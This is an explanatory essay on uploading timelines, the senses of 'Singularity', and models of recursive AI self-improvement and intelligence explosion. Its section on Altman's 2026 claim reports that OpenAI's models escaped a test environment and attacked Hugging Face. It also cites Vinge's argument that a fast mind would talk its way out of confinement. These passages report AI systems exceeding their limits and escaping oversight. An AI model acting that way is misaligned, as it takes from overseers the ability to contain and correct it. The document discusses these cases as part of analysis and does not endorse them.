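Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, briefly discusses uploading in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the first 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technological and societal challenges "likely put it outside the 5-10 year window".

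The remark is surprising, because Amodei is optimistic about the rest of biology. He predicts that powerful AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience in that same window, a tenfold increase in speed. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and many experiments have to be done in sequence. But even a tenfold increase would finish the hypothetical 40-year programme in four years. Amodei must either think uploading would take more than 50 to 100 years of ordinary research or expect social obstacles to hold it back, and he doesn't say which.

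In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans throughout those years. The commenter quotes a footnote from Amodei's essay, in which he accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI but predicts a smaller effect than people might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. For uploading, smarter AI would help mainly if it found ways to avoid slow physical work, for example by replacing cell cultures with accurate simulations.

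The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted AGI by 2029, along with a computer that passes the Turing test by conversing as a human would. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a collection of points from his 2024 book of that name, includes his forecast that machines will copy the contents of a living person's brain in the early 2040s. These dates imply a lag of 11 to 14 years. ScienceBlog's *Are cyborgs near?* reports that Kurzweil has also predicted uploading by the 2030s, which would make the lag between one and ten years.

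Kurzweil reaches his dates by extending exponential trends in technology, particularly the price of computing. That method suits computers better than brain scanning, which has no comparable record of steady progress towards copying a living brain.

### Scanning a living brain with tiny machines

Kurzweil's method also would not require destroying the brain. He proposes sending nanobots, machines too small to see, into a living person's brain to record the data that make up their memories and personality. He expects medical nanobots in the 2030s, built from diamond-like parts and with their own sensors and computers.

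Scanning the brain from inside would avoid the limits of today's scanners. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, resolves details of about 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). One type of light microscope can film living neurons at a resolution of about one micrometre, but it reaches only about a millimetre deep because tissue scatters the light. Tracing synapses takes a resolution more than 60 times finer than the microscope's.

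A nanobot would have to get close to the synapses. The gaps between brain cells are mostly a few tens of nanometres wide, so a machine with a sensor, a computer and a power supply would probably have to push the cells apart. A nanobot that stayed in the blood vessels would be many micrometres from most synapses and would have the same difficulty seeing through tissue that microscopes do.

The machines would also have to get their data out. The LessWrong essay suggests that no known channel could carry petabytes out of a living brain without damaging it. This is a good objection to a fast scan but a weaker one to a slow one. Sending two petabytes in a day would require about 185 gigabits a second. Sending them over a year would require about 500 megabits a second, which a fast home internet connection can provide.

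The two petabytes cover only the finished wiring map, which is far smaller than the raw images, so in a slow scan the nanobots would also have to trace the neurons inside the head, without overheating the tissue. The brain would keep changing in the meantime, so a scan that ran from January to December would combine synapses from different months into a brain that the person never had at any one moment.

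If somebody solved these problems, nanobots might be most useful for learning the update rules. A nanobot that stayed beside a synapse for weeks could record how the synapse changed, which microscopes that kill the tissue cannot do. The essay's author admits to not having studied nanobots closely, and none of these objections proves that they are impossible. But nobody has built anything like one, so there is little basis for expecting them by the 2040s.

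### How the lag could become indefinite

All these estimates assume that people keep trying to upload a person, which they might not do if few wanted the result. The essay estimates that running one upload would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year at $40,000 an hour, and expresses doubt that uploads could ever compete with AI for intellectual work. If they couldn't, the remaining customers would mostly be people who hoped to survive by being uploaded.

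In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) argues that choosing to upload is irrational because nobody can remove the risk that it fails to preserve the person. His argument seems weaker for someone with a week to live, who has less to lose. But AI might leave fewer people in that position, since Amodei expects it to speed up medical progress enough to double the human lifespan. Even so, one rich and determined customer would be enough for a first upload, and computing costs will probably fall, so weak demand seems more likely to lengthen the lag than to make it permanent.

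Governments might forbid uploading. The usual method kills the person, and a court might treat that as homicide even if the person had consented. Waiting until someone had died of natural causes would avoid the charge, but the brain starts to deteriorate soon after its blood supply stops. Governments might also ban digital minds of every kind. Caviola and Saad's respondents had mixed views on a moratorium on creating such minds until 2040, leaning slightly towards thinking it would be good. A moratorium like that would only delay uploading. Preventing it would require a permanent ban in every country with the necessary laboratories.

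If governments stopped AI development before AGI, brain researchers would lose the help that makes a short lag possible, and uploading would take several decades or more. If governments stopped it after AGI and barred people from using the most capable systems, the lag could grow from a few years to decades.

People might also lose control of advanced AI. Uploading would then depend on whether anyone survived to be scanned and whether the AI systems in control had any reason to allow it or do it themselves. An AI with no interest in human minds would have better uses for thousands of chips, so uploading might never happen, even though the AI could easily work out how to do it.

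Uploading could also fail if nobody learns the update rules. More money would help if the only problem were the number of measurements, although 10 billion of them would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion by the essay's estimate. It would help less if the rules depended on details that researchers could not measure in a dish or observe in a living brain. Laboratories could then make only uploads with frozen synapses, which could not live on as the people they copied.

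## What people mean by a Singularity

Writers use "Singularity" to mean at least three things: a point beyond which nobody can predict events, a long acceleration of technology that ends with people merging with machines, and a feedback loop in which intelligence improves itself. AI could bring about one of these without the others.

The comparison with mathematics came before any of them. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quotes this in his 1993 essay, but he thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

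### A horizon for prediction

Vinge starts by comparing people with animals, which often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection does. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks that a mind that could run such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. He calls this a Singularity because people's models of the world would stop working at that point. He suggests that science fiction writers felt it first. They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable.

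His Singularity requires superhuman intelligence, but it could come about in any of four ways:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman themselves.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge relied mainly on the trend in computer hardware, and his outer date of 2030 is now close. He also described how he could be wrong. If machines cannot think, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware would improve for a while and then level off because its design would become too complex for people to manage, and no machine would wake up. Progress would then end, though people might see the result as a golden age.

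People can probably predict more about what follows a Singularity than the horizon metaphor suggests. A chess beginner cannot predict a champion program's next move, but can predict that the program will win. Similarly, nobody could list a superintelligence's inventions in advance, but its computers would still need electricity. On an email list for technology enthusiasts, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge whether people could understand the superhuman beings who might succeed them. If people could understand even a few of those beings' constraints, they could still make some predictions.

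### Acceleration and merger

Ray Kurzweil's Singularity changes people as well as machines. Daniel Smith, a blogger at *The Times of Israel*, quotes his definitions. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that human intelligence would expand "by a factor of trillions" by merging with its nonbiological form. His 2024 book describes minds freed from the skull and expanded "millions-fold". Kurzweil told Science Friday that he still expects this in 2045, although according to the review in Nautilus, the new book puts it some time in the 2040s.

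In this picture, computers in the cloud add capacity to a living brain. The uploading Kurzweil also predicts would instead copy the brain. The size of the expansion is hard to interpret. The two definitions are far apart, since a trillionfold increase is about 40 doublings and a millionfold increase is about 20. There is also no accepted test of intelligence on which a doubled score would mean twice the intelligence. IQ scores only rank people against one another. Computing power can double, but a brain with access to a million times more of it would not necessarily be a million times more intelligent.

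The philosopher Susan Schneider objects in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that people who enhance themselves this radically may end their own lives without knowing it. In the same article, Kurzweil describes expanding how we think as the definition of being human. That may be true of humanity, but it doesn't address Schneider's concern about whether the individual survives.

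### The intelligence explosion and the three schools

The third sense is the "intelligence explosion" that Good predicted. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, separated it from the other two senses and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
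| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and the process races to superintelligence |

In the strong version of the claim, an intelligence explosion works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 1.1 others of similar size on average, the fiftieth round produces about 117 improvements. If each triggers only 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total.

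Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict the technology of 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips. This forecast contradicts the strong horizon claim, which rules out predictions about a period after smarter-than-human minds might exist. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will continue at the pace set by human engineers.

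Individual writers don't fit the schools as neatly. Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon, and Vinge does call superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", but later in the same essay he says the same of the "intellectual runaway". A University of Sydney article, written in response to claims that the Singularity had begun, says the term has a precise meaning and credits Vinge with defining it as machines that surpass people and begin improving themselves. Vinge did expect such a runaway, but he also allowed for a Singularity that began with enhanced people, so the article's definition is narrower than his.

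### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example because its value goes to infinity. Whether a growing quantity reaches one depends on how its growth rate changes.

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate. If x is the size of an economy or the power of a computer, then

dx/dt = r x, so x(t) = x₀ eʳᵗ

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date, so no date on the curve is special. Kurzweil's date of 2045 must therefore be the year in which he expects technology to reach some chosen level.

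In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with x itself. The simplest case is

dx/dt = k x², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t)

Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the next take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and infinitely many of them fit into 20 years:

| Year | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Hyperbolic, first doubling in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
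| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

Any fixed exponent greater than 1, not just 2, makes x reach infinity at a finite date, although an exponent only slightly above 1 puts that date much later.

No physical process would follow the hyperbolic curve to the end. Under the formula, the eleventh to twentieth doublings would together take about a week, and no factory could build copies of itself that fast. Once the doubling time fell to the shortest time in which machines could reproduce, it would stop shrinking and growth would become exponential. Later, shortages of energy and material would slow growth.

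An author can predict a Singularity without expecting anything to become infinite. In his strong claim, Yudkowsky says the growth in intelligence stops at physical limits. Vinge writes of an "exponential runaway", which would not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. He uses the word to mean the failure of people's models, much as an infinity in a physical theory suggests that the theory no longer applies.

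### Three cases

Three invented cases show how much the senses of "Singularity" differ. In the first, world output grows 30% a year for 30 years while people direct everything and no machine is smarter than they are. In the second, a superintelligence exists, but courts, hospitals and companies adopt its ideas so slowly that life hardly changes. In the third, an AI system improves suddenly inside one laboratory, and nobody outside has noticed yet.

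| Case | Horizon | Acceleration | Merger | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% growth under human direction | No | Yes | No | No |
| Superintelligence, slow institutions | In part | No | No | Only if AI improved itself to that level |
| Sudden leap in one laboratory | Only if it passes human level | Not yet | No | Only if the AI's own work caused it |

If output grew 30% a year, it would double every 2.6 years and grow about 2,600-fold in three decades. Most people would call that a transformation, but Vinge would not call it a Singularity, because he says that progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The growth rate is also constant, so output would rise exponentially and would not become infinite at any finite time.

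If institutions are slow to change, a superhuman mind could exist, which is Vinge's condition for a Singularity, while people could still predict the next year fairly well. For example, the superintelligence might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trials might take eight years. Vinge would probably doubt that this could last. He argues that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and that companies and armies compete too hard to leave such an advantage unused. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, could be over before any hospital buys the superintelligence, because the term refers only to how the superintelligence came about.

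In the laboratory case, the cause of the leap matters more than its size. If the model found the improvement and then used its new ability to find a bigger one, a feedback loop has begun. If a researcher found it instead, there is no loop, and progress might return to its usual pace the following month. Either way, a sudden leap would count against the view that progress follows a smooth curve.

None of these cases is yet a Singularity in the broader sense of a transformation of civilization driven by greater-than-human intelligence. The fast-growing economy lacks such intelligence, and the superintelligence has not yet transformed anything. The laboratory might have such intelligence, but it has not had time to change the world.

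### AGI, superintelligence and uploads

AGI and superintelligence are kinds of system, whereas a Singularity is an event in the world. AGI could arrive and spread through the economy like earlier technologies, without improving itself or making the future unpredictable. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, treats AGI as a milestone that could come before a Singularity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also treats the two as separate. According to Shivam, he said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he has since dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up".

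Most senses of "Singularity" don't in principle require AI. Accelerating change doesn't depend on any particular technology. Yudkowsky's own example of an intelligence explosion is people with brain–computer interfaces who use their improved minds to design better interfaces. The speed of the explosion would depend on the method. A population that enhanced its children genetically would have to wait a couple of decades for each round of improvement.

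Uploads could also close the loop if they were cheap enough to run in large numbers and could work on better uploads. It is less clear whether they would create a horizon. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. An upload on a faster computer would be weakly superhuman. Vinge doubts that this is enough, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. To become strongly superhuman, uploads would have to redesign their minds as well as speed them up.

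Kurzweil's definition is the exception, because it requires people to merge with AI. AI that left humanity unchanged would not satisfy it, however capable the AI became.

Vinge thought that enhancing people was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested that the internet, a combination of people and machines, might bring on the Singularity first. So far AI has advanced much faster than brain interfaces, and the internet has contributed mainly the text that companies use to train their models.

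### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, uses "Singularity" to mean something gradual. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is past the event horizon, but also that the Singularity "happens bit by bit". He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

Altman's essay draws on all three schools. The event horizon comes from Vinge's, though Altman also makes many predictions about what lies beyond it. He describes AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and admits that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He writes that the merger "happens slowly", and that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is one smooth curve. This fairly describes an exponential, but because an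 exponential looks the same from every point on it, the curve can't show that the Singularity began in 2025 rather than 1975.

In July 2026 Altman went further and told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk made the same claim on X. Both spoke soon after news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that in a real Singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. His point about the incident is sound, but none of the three schools includes independent goals in its definition. An AI could improve itself explosively while pursuing the goal its developers gave it.

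The summary of *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), which Fortune magazine published in November, described a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. This is a weaker test than Vinge's, and people might disagree about whether it had been met, since many office workers could not keep up with the software of the 1990s.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the executives who say we have reached the Singularity never define the word. He tries several definitions himself, arguing that people can still switch AI systems off and have not merged with them. He also lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that current systems can do. That list is a test for AGI, so failing it would not rule out a Singularity in the sense of accelerating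 change.

Some evidence points to acceleration, though it is uneven. Shivam cites figures showing that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, and that its gaps between major models averaged about 60 days in 2026. More frequent releases may partly reflect marketing, so the measured growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is better evidence. Neither trend shows that AI has surpassed people overall or begun to improve itself without them.

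Nick Bostrom doubts that anyone would notice crossing into a Singularity. In comments that The Week quotes, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything seems the same to a traveller who has passed the event horizon. If he is right, the fact that daily life still seems ordinary isn't evidence for or against Altman's claim.

### Loose talk and religion

Critics have made Marcus's complaint for years. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports the view of Michael Anissimov, himself a transhumanist, that competing interpretations had left the word without any useful meaning. Yudkowsky was also annoyed to see them mixed together. He wanted to keep the schools separate and insisted that a definition come with an argument. He says an old definition of the Singularity, as the time when technology develops fastest, fails because some period must fit that description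 and nothing follows from it.

Others say the idea is religious. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* compares Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus. An essay for the Social Science Research Council treats warnings about AI as a new form of old end-times beliefs, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. Critics can find plenty of religious language in writing about the Singularity. Vinge, for example, imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and ends by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson on God as mind grown beyond our comprehension.

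Yudkowsky replies that people who dismiss the Singularity as "geek religion" have usually missed all three arguments. A prediction can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. Forecasts of nuclear war also describe fire and the end of the world, but nuclear weapons are real. The resemblance is still a good reason to ask what would change a believer's mind. Vinge and Kurzweil do fairly well here because they gave dates, which can pass without the predicted event. A prediction of a gradual, undefined Singularity can't be proved wrong in that way.

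Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* makes a different criticism, based on work by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi. They see language models as a social technology, closer to a library or a market than to a newborn god, because the models connect users with the people who wrote the training text. This description fits a chatbot that answers from its training better than a system that runs experiments and acts on the results.

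Muehlhauser (2012) avoids the word "Singularity", noting that people associate it with claims he does not defend. He argues more narrowly that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that it would quite probably lead to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion, and that the explosion could be disastrous or enormously beneficial, depending on whether people controlled it. Someone can accept the forecast of human-level AI and still reject the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow.

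## Whether AI that improves AI would cause a Singularity

An intelligence explosion needs AI that improves AI, a process researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Each system has to be better than the last at producing its successor, and the gains have to continue well past human ability. I. J. Good thought this would follow almost automatically once machines were clever enough. Later writers have tried to identify the assumptions behind his view.

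### Good's argument and its condition

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the passage often leave out the condition, as Gizmodo points out. The condition affects whether people could stop inventing things after an intelligence explosion, because they would urgently need a way to control a disobedient machine. It doesn't affect whether the explosion would happen, since a machine that ignored its makers could still design a better one. Even so, Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

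Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He gave a reason to think that the machine could design a better one, but he did not show how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the machine would do it. Good (1962) had already suggested that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

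### Chalmers's three claims

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that critics could say exactly which part they reject:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. That will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. That will lead to superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

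He expected human-level AI within centuries and allowed decades for each later step. In all three claims, he assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest might stop them. He measures intelligence by what a system does, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

### How brain emulation supports the argument

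Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that people could in principle emulate a brain. As far as biologists can tell, the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaved roughly like a human would count as human-level AI.

If a copied brain could think on a computer, then human-level thought does not require living tissue. That would show human-level AI is possible, even if nobody ever builds it by copying a brain, and engineers could look for an easier design.

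The mathematician Roger Penrose rejects the argument because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can imitate. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes. People who believe that a nonphysical mind steers the brain have a stronger objection, since engineers might have no way to build such a mind. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but does not rule it out.

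Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument implies a date. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

### From human level to beyond it

Chalmers's second claim depends on how people make the first human-level AI. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children.

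Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either. Once an upload matches the original person, making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent. To exceed human intelligence, researchers would have to run uploads faster, run many together, or alter them. Emulation therefore supports the claim that human-level AI is possible, but gives little support to the claim that something better would soon follow.

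Training a network is much easier to extend. Developers can use more data, a larger network or a better learning method, as they have for years. A model trained on human writing might level off near the ability of the people who wrote it. Developers partly avoid this by also training models on problems whose answers a program can check, so that the models can find solutions no person has written down. This works well for computer code and mathematical proofs, but it is harder to see how it would work for political judgement, which no program can check.

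### From there to superintelligence

The third claim is that the previous step repeats many times. Suppose each system builds a successor that is δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if δ is 1.1 and seven if δ is 2.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even an infinite series of them raises intelligence by only about 21% in total.

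Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He contrasts Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. But Turing's computers were not better than Turing at designing computers, so the example shows that talent matters without showing whether designers can keep producing better designers.

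The argument also needs a scale of intelligence, and Chalmers admits that growth that looks explosive on one scale may look steady on another, such as a logarithmic one. He avoids this problem by replacing intelligence with any specific ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. An explosion in programming ability would spread to other traits only if they rose along with it, which he thinks is more likely for scientific ability than for wisdom or happiness.

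Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will decide against it. He considers war and energy shortages less likely.

### Machines that think faster

A separate argument requires no increase in intelligence, only in speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996, both of which Chalmers describes. Suppose human-level designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the next doubling still takes them two years of thinking, but they think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The following ones take six months, three months and so on:

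2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. If both happened, with each new machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years, unless physical limits prevented it.

But designing a chip also involves making and testing it. Suppose that this takes six of the original 24 months and thinking takes the other 18. Faster designers would shorten only the thinking. Successive doublings would then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and would never take less than six. Doubling computer speed every six months would still be astonishing, but it would be ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

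### A model of software that improves itself

Developers can install better software on chips they already own, without waiting for factories. Economists' models of research give a simple way to work out whether software improvements would speed up or die away.

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work AI can do on a fixed number of chips. Let C be all the research done so far. Then

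A = Cʳ  and  dC/dt = kA

The exponent r is the return on research. Doubling accumulated research improves software by a factor of 2ʳ. In the second equation, AI does the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month. The constant k only sets the overall pace.

To double A, accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). For the next doubling, the amount of research needed is larger by that same factor, but the AI does it twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. At exactly 1 they stay equal, and below 1 they get longer. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

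| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 years |

Take r = 2. The first doubling takes 12 months, and the next ones take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3. The total is a geometric series:

12 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, take 39.7 months. Because the growth is hyperbolic, the formula then puts infinitely many more doublings in the remaining five or six weeks. But a chip can do only a limited amount of useful work per second, however good its software is, so r would have to fall at some point. The model doesn't show whether that would happen after three doublings or thirty.

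Mathematically, r = 1 is the line between an explosion and no explosion, but people living through the change would hardly notice if r were slightly above or below it. With r at 1.05, ten doublings take about 9 years, and with r at 0.95 they take about 12. The sudden transformation that Good had in mind requires a value well above 1.

The model assumes that AI does all of the research, but any part that still needed people would slow down the rest. It leaves out the computing power that experiments use and the months that a large training run takes. It also treats better software as equivalent to more researchers of the same quality, so it may understate how fast research would progress if the new researchers had better ideas.

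### What is r?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. They found that software had probably improved faster, which would put r, the ratio of the two rates, above 1. They conclude that the first AI able to do all of AI research might produce far more capable systems within months, without new chips.

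Growth rates give a rough estimate of r. When research effort and software efficiency both grow exponentially, r is the logarithm of software's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of research effort's. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, r would be about 1.6 (log 3 ÷ log 2) if research effort doubled each year, and about 2.7 if it grew by 50% each year.

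But researchers also run experiments on computers. If the computing power available for experiments grew 4.6-fold a year, as it has for training, and experiments drove progress, r would be log 3 ÷ log 4.6, or 0.72. The same history is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether progress came mainly from people or from chips. If it came mainly from chips, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would not help much.

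Others doubt that the existing data can settle this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. A commenter on another post, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objects that half the inputs to one of that post's estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worries that readers will mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The mathematics helps show what the disagreement is about, but the estimates of r are too weak to show which side is right.

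### Running out of chips for experiments

Eth and Davidson acknowledge two obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI might take months to train. They answer that better algorithms have already made experiments and training more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter.

This is a reasonable reply, but developers can't use the full benefit of the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. Suppose a training run takes three months and a new method needs half the computing power for the same result. Developers can finish in six weeks with a model no more capable than before, or take the full three months and get a better one. To make each generation both faster to train and more capable, they need efficiency to improve quickly enough for both. In addition, some methods that work on small models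 fail on large ones, and only a large, expensive run will reveal this.

If software ran into these limits, AI might still speed up the supply of chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, separates the software feedback loop from one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which AI increases chip production. The chip loops would run more slowly because they include physical work, such as building factories, but they would also raise the limit that a fixed number of chips puts on software.

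### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that believers in an intelligence explosion need strong evidence for such rapid, sustained growth and haven't supplied it. One of his reasons for doubting it is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

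The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. An explosion would fail only if they got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, so r for chip density was far above 1 even though each doubling was harder than the last.

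Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that returns to AI research won't diminish. All the evidence about r comes from human researchers working on AI of human level or below, and an explosion would need r to stay high through many doublings beyond that range. Progress in a field can also stop suddenly. For example, once programmers have found the fastest possible way to sort a list, they can't improve on it.

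### Companies already have thousands of minds

The writer Ramez Naam has pointed out that large companies already do something like self-improvement. A chip company employs thousands of engineers, who use its latest chips to design the next ones. Together they are far more capable than any one person, yet chips have improved at a fairly steady pace rather than explosively.

His comparison is a good reason to doubt that the first human-level AI would change much by itself. One more researcher in a field of thousands makes little difference, even one who can work nonstop. The comparison is less convincing if there are many copies of the AI. Better AI software would give an AI company more researchers, who could then improve the software further, whereas better chips have never given a chip company more engineers. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do an AI researcher's whole job,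 companies will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

Simply adding researchers may still speed up progress less than hoped. Under Hanson's square-root rule, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress only about 32 times as fast. So the value of r depends on how well researchers can work in parallel.

### From better software to a changed world

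An explosion in software could also end without transforming civilization. AI might become extraordinarily good at writing AI programs while remaining only fairly good at running a hospital. Chalmers thinks some abilities may improve indirectly, because a better programmer can build a system specifically for the hospital. But that system would need to learn what works there, and some of that knowledge comes only from treating patients and waiting to see how they do.

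Physical work would limit how quickly fusion reactors and new drugs arrive, as it would for uploading. So a software explosion might create superintelligence in a year but still take a decade or more to produce changes that everybody would call a Singularity.

### Self-improvement on a small scale

Researchers have already built loops in which AI improves AI. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), sorts them by what the system changes: its training data, its internal numbers, the code of an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks), the computing infrastructure, or the research process as a whole. In every loop, the system proposes a change, tries it, tests the result, keeps what worked and starts again.

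In July 2026 the startup Weco announced one of the most ambitious of these loops, AIDE². One agent spent eight days rewriting another's code, and Weco says the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. Weco claims only the lowest of three levels of self-improvement.

Making a system better does not make it better at improving systems, and that ability is much harder to show. For example, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues turned off a model's training tools and let it directly edit its own weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

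Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Five of the eight sessions reported under the main procedure ended with the model withdrawing its edit. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had yet repeated the experiment independently. The experiment shows a model improving itself once, but an intelligence explosion needs the improved model to make a further and better edit.

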